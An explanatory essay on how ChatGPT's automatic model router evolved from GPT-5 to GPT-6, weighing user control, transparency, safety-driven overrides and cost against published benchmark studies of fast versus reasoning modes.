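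OpenAI's next changes seem to have combined automatic choice with user control rather than alternated between them. According to OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1, which Willison quoted in November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think before answering, while Auto continued to route each question to a model. In 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider for how much thought went into an answer. It wrote that moving to higher effort should feel like the same model taking extra time, not like a switch to a different one. KNTS reported in *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* that the slider did switch models at first, with the lowest setting still running on GPT-5.5 Instant and Medium and High using GPT-5.6 Sol. With GPT-6, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, powers every level from Instant to Extra High, and only Pro uses another, according to OpenAI's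 help page.

Even then, either the user or the model has to set the effort. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) warned that higher effort takes longer and uses up message limits sooner, and advised starting at the lowest setting and raising it if the answer isn't good enough. That is sensible, but it means users do the router's job by hand, and it only works if they can recognize a bad answer. If the model sets its own effort, the company still trains it to weigh quality against cost, so users have the same reasons to distrust the result as they had with the router. Free and Go users have less control in either case. KNTS reported that they would get GPT-5.6 Luna and a Think button instead of the slider.

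### Choosing, hiding and preventing

Much of the dispute conflates three separate decisions: choosing a model for the user, hiding which model was chosen, and preventing the user from changing it. A router that displays its choice and has an off switch does only the first. Altman's August 8 list of fixes, reproduced in Willison (2025), addressed each decision separately, with a better decision boundary for choosing the model, a display of which model is answering, and an easier way for users to turn on reasoning.

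Separating them shows that some of the opponents agreed more than they seemed to. Turley defended automatic choice as the default but also wanted a setting for people who preferred to pick. Newton accepted that there were good reasons to eliminate model pickers, and asked for transparency wherever companies couldn't offer control. Schmalbach objected almost entirely to the hiding. The columnist M.G. Siegler thought OpenAI's overall change might be right for the product but called taking models away in an instant "dumb". Only Thompson, as Mowshowitz described him, wanted OpenAI to do nearly everything out of sight.

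Users can have a choice of model without always being told which one ChatGPT used. With GPT-5.5, paid users could turn automatic switching off, so OpenAI didn't prevent them from choosing. But if they left it on, ChatGPT might not show that it had used the reasoning model when the reasoning was brief, according to OpenAI's help page.

### The facts in dispute

The case for automatic choice assumes that people who never open the model menu benefit when a router sends their questions to a reasoning model. Whether they benefit depends on how often the router does this and whether they value the better answer more than the time spent waiting for it.

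Defenders of user control assume that experienced users choose models better than the router does. A fair test would have both choose models for the same questions and compare the quality, time and cost of the answers, but neither side offered such a test in August 2025. Outsiders could also test the suspicion that OpenAI used the router to save money if the company published the share of messages sent to the reasoning model. They could check whether that share fell when computing power was scarce, though they would also need to know whether the questions had become easier.

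Supporters of a single model believe it can judge difficulty better than a separate router. It may have an advantage because a router must choose a model before any model has tried the question, while a reasoning model might detect partway through that the problem is harder than it looked. Whether it then keeps working depends on its training and how much computation the user's plan allows.

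## Where the sides disagree and what the evidence shows

### Do people choose well unaided?

Sam Altman published the most useful figures on August 10, 2025, three days after the launch. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) took these figures as evidence that few people had used the old model picker to upgrade from GPT-4o. Before the launch, 93% of Plus subscribers used neither o3 nor o4-mini on a typical day, although their subscription included both.

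Altman's figures don't prove that users chose badly. Someone who wants a recipe or a politer email doesn't need a reasoning model, and Altman didn't say how many people had asked questions that reasoning would have helped answer, or whether answers got better. His figures also count users, not messages, so a subscriber who got one reasoned answer counts as much as one who used Thinking all day.

The figures also combine messages that the router sent to the reasoning model with messages for which users selected that model themselves. Some Plus subscribers were no doubt trying out the new release, and OpenAI had moved GPT-5 Thinking into the main menu the day before. The router more likely caused the rise among free users, since so few of them had chosen to use reasoning before.

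No published study appears to have tested the router directly by giving the same questions to Auto, Fast and Thinking. Several studies have compared a fast setting with a reasoning one, and their results give a rough idea of how much choosing the right setting could help.

Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, used 193 questions from an official sample paper for a British exam taken by doctors training in internal medicine. Working in ChatGPT Plus, they submitted each question three times to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, and three times to GPT-5.2 Thinking. Instant answered 94.8% correctly and Thinking 97.2%. They then counted a model as right on a question if it succeeded in at least two of its three tries:

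| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 183 |
| Only Thinking right | 6 |
| Only Instant right | 1 |
| Both wrong | 3 |

A student who never selected Thinking would get 184 questions right, and one who always selected it would get 189. A student who always chose the right model for the question would get 190, and would need Thinking for only six questions. The models disagreed on so few questions that the difference between their scores could be chance. The exam mostly tests recall, which probably favors the fast model.

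*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger set, 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with thinking on and 95.5% with it off. Turning thinking on corrected 38 wrong answers and made three correct answers wrong.

Sivri, Ozden and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap in *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, where they asked ChatGPT to name 196 structures on X-ray images. ChatGPT scored 60.7% in normal mode and 77.6% in thinking mode. But they used a different prompt for each mode, so the prompts may explain part of the gap.

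On the two written exams, a person who ignores the model menu loses only a few points, and a person who always picks Thinking usually waits longer without getting a better answer. Few questions need Thinking, and it is hard to know in advance which ones. Routers have not shown much skill at this either. Wang and colleagues, who work at the AI company Fastino Labs, measured how closely six commercial routers matched their choice of model to the difficulty of the question. On their scale, 1 means that harder questions always went to the more capable model and 0 means no relationship. None scored above 0.20. Most sent nearly all the questions from a given benchmark to the same model, whatever their difficulty. Five of the 14 settings tended to use expensive models for questions with shorter answers, which are usually easier and cost less to answer.

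None of these studies had people choose a model for each question so, as in August 2025, there is still no direct test comparing users' choices with the router's.

### Do people want better answers if they must wait?

On December 11, 2025, four months after introducing the router, OpenAI stopped automatic switching for Free and Go users. Their messages went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a tools menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

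OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it made the change "to maximize choice", which is odd because free users could already select Thinking. After the change, they always got a quick answer unless they asked for a reasoned one, whereas before they could get a reasoned one without asking.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI gave WIRED a clearer reason: feedback showed that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. A single unnamed source also told WIRED that the router had hurt the number of daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The two accounts are compatible, since people who leave rather than wait are showing a preference, but OpenAI published no numbers for either.

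If 7% of free users still got a reasoned answer on a given day, as in August, and one in ten of them stayed away the next day because of the wait, daily use among free users would fall by 0.7%. A company that treats daily active users as a key measure of success would probably notice even a drop that small.

Cost is the other obvious explanation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argued that OpenAI was counting on many free users not checking which model they had. The Decoder also pointed to the expense of sending more questions to reasoning models. Cost would explain why only the cheapest plans lost the router, but so would user preference, because people who pay $20 a month for better models are presumably more willing to wait for them. OpenAI told WIRED that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved, which fits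 both explanations.

The Decoder thought OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. It criticized the "Answer now" button, which cuts the reasoning short, and advised anyone who wanted quality never to press it. The exam results suggest that this advice is too strict, since the fast model answered most of those questions correctly. But The Decoder had a good point about people who don't know they have a choice. If free users returned to their habits from before GPT-5, when under 1% used reasoning on a given day, at least six in seven of those who had been getting reasoning stopped getting it.

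People who deliberately choose reasoning also seem to dislike waiting. The thinking-time control of September 2025 had Standard and Extended settings, plus Light and Heavy for Pro subscribers only. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened Standard and Light because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to Standard on February 3. OpenAI didn't explain how it measured this preference. In usage data, a person who was satisfied with a quick answer could easily look the same as one who gave up on a slow one. Shorter reasoning also saves OpenAI money.

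In January, OpenAI also mistakenly shortened reasoning in the Extended setting and didn't restore it until February 4. For 25 days, subscribers who had chosen Extended to get more reasoning got less than before. The Thinking mode that Diyasena and colleagues tested likely also changed partway through their study, because they collected answers with the default settings between December 16 and February 1.

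Waiting longer for an answer doesn't always improve it. On the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1% and 59.8% at all four thinking-time settings, even though the Heavy setting used about twice as much computation as Light. The Pro tier scored 61.6%, or 63.1% with extended thinking.

OpenAI has since tried to make the choice less stark. GPT-6, introduced in ChatGPT in October 2026, can begin answering while it is still thinking and add findings later. Users can read something right away, but they may have to revise their view when the rest arrives.

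### May a provider override an explicit choice?

In September 2025, OpenAI also began using the router for safety, sending parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. On October 3, it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead. OpenAI had updated Instant with guidance from mental health experts and reported that the model now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and faster.

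The rule applied to anyone who had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, so a subscriber who had picked GPT-4o could get an answer from GPT-5 Instant. Ordinarily, the router chose a model only for people who had left the choice to it.

The case for overriding the user's choice of model is that failing to switch could do much more harm than switching needlessly. If the router misses someone in danger, someone could die, whereas a needless switch usually means an answer in a style the user dislikes. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to calm conversations with people in distress and direct them to crisis services where appropriate. A person in acute distress is also poorly placed to consider which model would be safest.

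But the same reasoning leads to many needless switches, because acute distress is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve it, and that the router detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly switch 90 conversations and wrongly switch 999, so about 11 in 12 of the switches would be wrong. These rates are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones, but any detector for a rare condition has this problem.

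Users who had selected GPT-4o could reasonably object to the safety rule. OpenAI had restored that model in August because subscribers asked for it, but the rule could switch them to another model during an emotional conversation, when GPT-4o's manner might matter most to them. OpenAI said in its October note that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked, which only helps people who already suspect a switch. A visible notice would remove the secrecy and keep the protection, although some people in distress might take it as a sign that ChatGPT was handing them off.

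News reports in December made it sound as though OpenAI had abandoned this protection for free users. The Decoder, following WIRED, wrote that the rollback had removed a safety feature and that OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI no longer sent sensitive conversations to its reasoning model.

The October note suggests that the rollback changed less than reported. OpenAI had already started sending these conversations to the fast model two months earlier. From December 11, Free and Go users were on that model's successor by default, so a free user in distress would have reached a fast model before and after the rollback. The reports seem to describe the September arrangement. OpenAI's December note refers only to automatic switching "for reasoning" and doesn't mention safety routing.

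OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026 but said ChatGPT could still switch models for safety purposes. The conflict had probably eased by then, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February.

OpenAI also overrides users' model choices to manage capacity. According to its help page for GPT-6, subscribers on the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro get GPT-5.6 Thinking instead. Subscribers can look up that rule in advance, but they have no comparable way to predict when the safety system will switch them to another model.

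### Are separate models needed?

During 2026, OpenAI gradually removed the router from ordinary chats. Its release notes record the main steps:

| Date | Plans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Free, Go | Automatic switching ends |
| March 17, 2026 | Plus, Pro and workplace plans | Auto becomes a switch in a settings panel |
| June 10, 2026 | Plus, Pro | The picker lists levels from Instant upward, and users decide whether Instant may switch to Medium |
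| August 6, 2026 | Plus, Pro | A slider sets how much the model thinks |
| September 14, 2026 | Plus, Pro | Automatic switching ends, except for safety |

The June change replaced the names of models with levels of effort. Standard thinking became Medium, Extended became High, Heavy became Extra High, and Light was removed. In August, OpenAI announced that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, now powered both Instant answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro. This conflicts with KNTS, which reported a different model at the lowest setting, but that report may describe an early stage of the change.

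The September step is more surprising. Once one model served every level, OpenAI could have let it set its own effort by default. Instead, it told Plus and Pro users to select a level when they wanted more reasoning. So manual control replaced the router in ChatGPT, at least for these subscribers. Many of them had demanded that control in August 2025, but those who never touched the slider lost automatic reasoning, as free users had nine months earlier.

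Business customers still have an automatic option, a setting called Higher intelligence that lets ChatGPT think for longer while Instant is selected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says this may use up the customer's reasoning allowance. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI did not count automatic switches toward the limits on manual use. Business customers now have a new reason to want accurate switching, because unnecessary reasoning can leave them with less for the questions that need it.

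Research on small open models suggests that a single model can learn when to think. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trained one to choose among three modes of reasoning. Its accuracy stayed within one to two points of the accuracy achieved by always reasoning at length. Its answers were shorter by a factor of 4.2 on GSM8K (easy math problems), 1.7 on the harder MATH-500, and only 1.1 on AIME, a difficult competition.

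A model could produce that pattern by recognizing each benchmark's style, which is the weakness Wang and colleagues found in commercial routers. But *Learning When to Think* also found that the model's choices followed the difficulty levels within MATH-500, which it had never seen in training. This is better evidence that it had learned something about difficulty itself.

*CounterRoute* (2026) compared letting a model choose whether to reason with forcing it to reason or to answer directly. The model scored 78.8% with answers of 534 words when forced to reason, and 67.8% with 22 words when forced to answer directly. When it could choose, it reasoned on 90–100% of questions in three benchmarks where reasoning helped a lot, and mostly answered directly where reasoning made little difference or did harm. But putting the decision inside the model did not stop it from overthinking easy questions.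 It still reasoned on every GSM8K problem, for a gain of under five points.

A single model also avoids the extra computation of switching models in the middle of a conversation. Wang and colleagues point out that a model stores results from the text it has already processed, so a different model would have to process that text again. They did not test long conversations, but the problem seems likely to grow with the length of the chat.

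Their other results suggest that elaborate routing may add little. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, scored only 1.6 percentage points below the best model they tested and cost 96% less. Even when the difficulty of each question was known perfectly, a router with two models came within one point of the best router with any number of models. When the cheap model is that good, a router has little to gain. The 24-point gap between GPT-5's minimal and high reasoning effort suggests that this was not true of GPT-5 in August 2025.

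OpenAI still uses separate models. Free and Go users still get Luna, and the Pro level runs on GPT-6 Astra. The user's plan and chosen level now determine the model, whereas in 2025 the router tried to choose one based on the question. According to a later version of OpenAI's help page, GPT-6.2 is rolling out in Chat under the same two headings, Instant and Thinking.

Automatic model choice has returned in products that work with less supervision. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working on a user's projects between conversations. They first ran on GPT-6 Astra. On November 3, Sood (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that dots would also use GPT-6.1 Terra and choose between models automatically, even for different parts of one task. Automatic choice makes more sense for dots than for chat because the user is often away and a delay of a few minutes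 matters less.

It also brings back the worry about cost. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on ChatGPT at OpenAI, said Terra was faster, had a more pleasant personality, and would help OpenAI offer dots to more people. The last point suggests that Terra is cheaper or easier to supply than Astra. If a dot uses Terra for a step that needed the stronger model, the user may see only the finished work.
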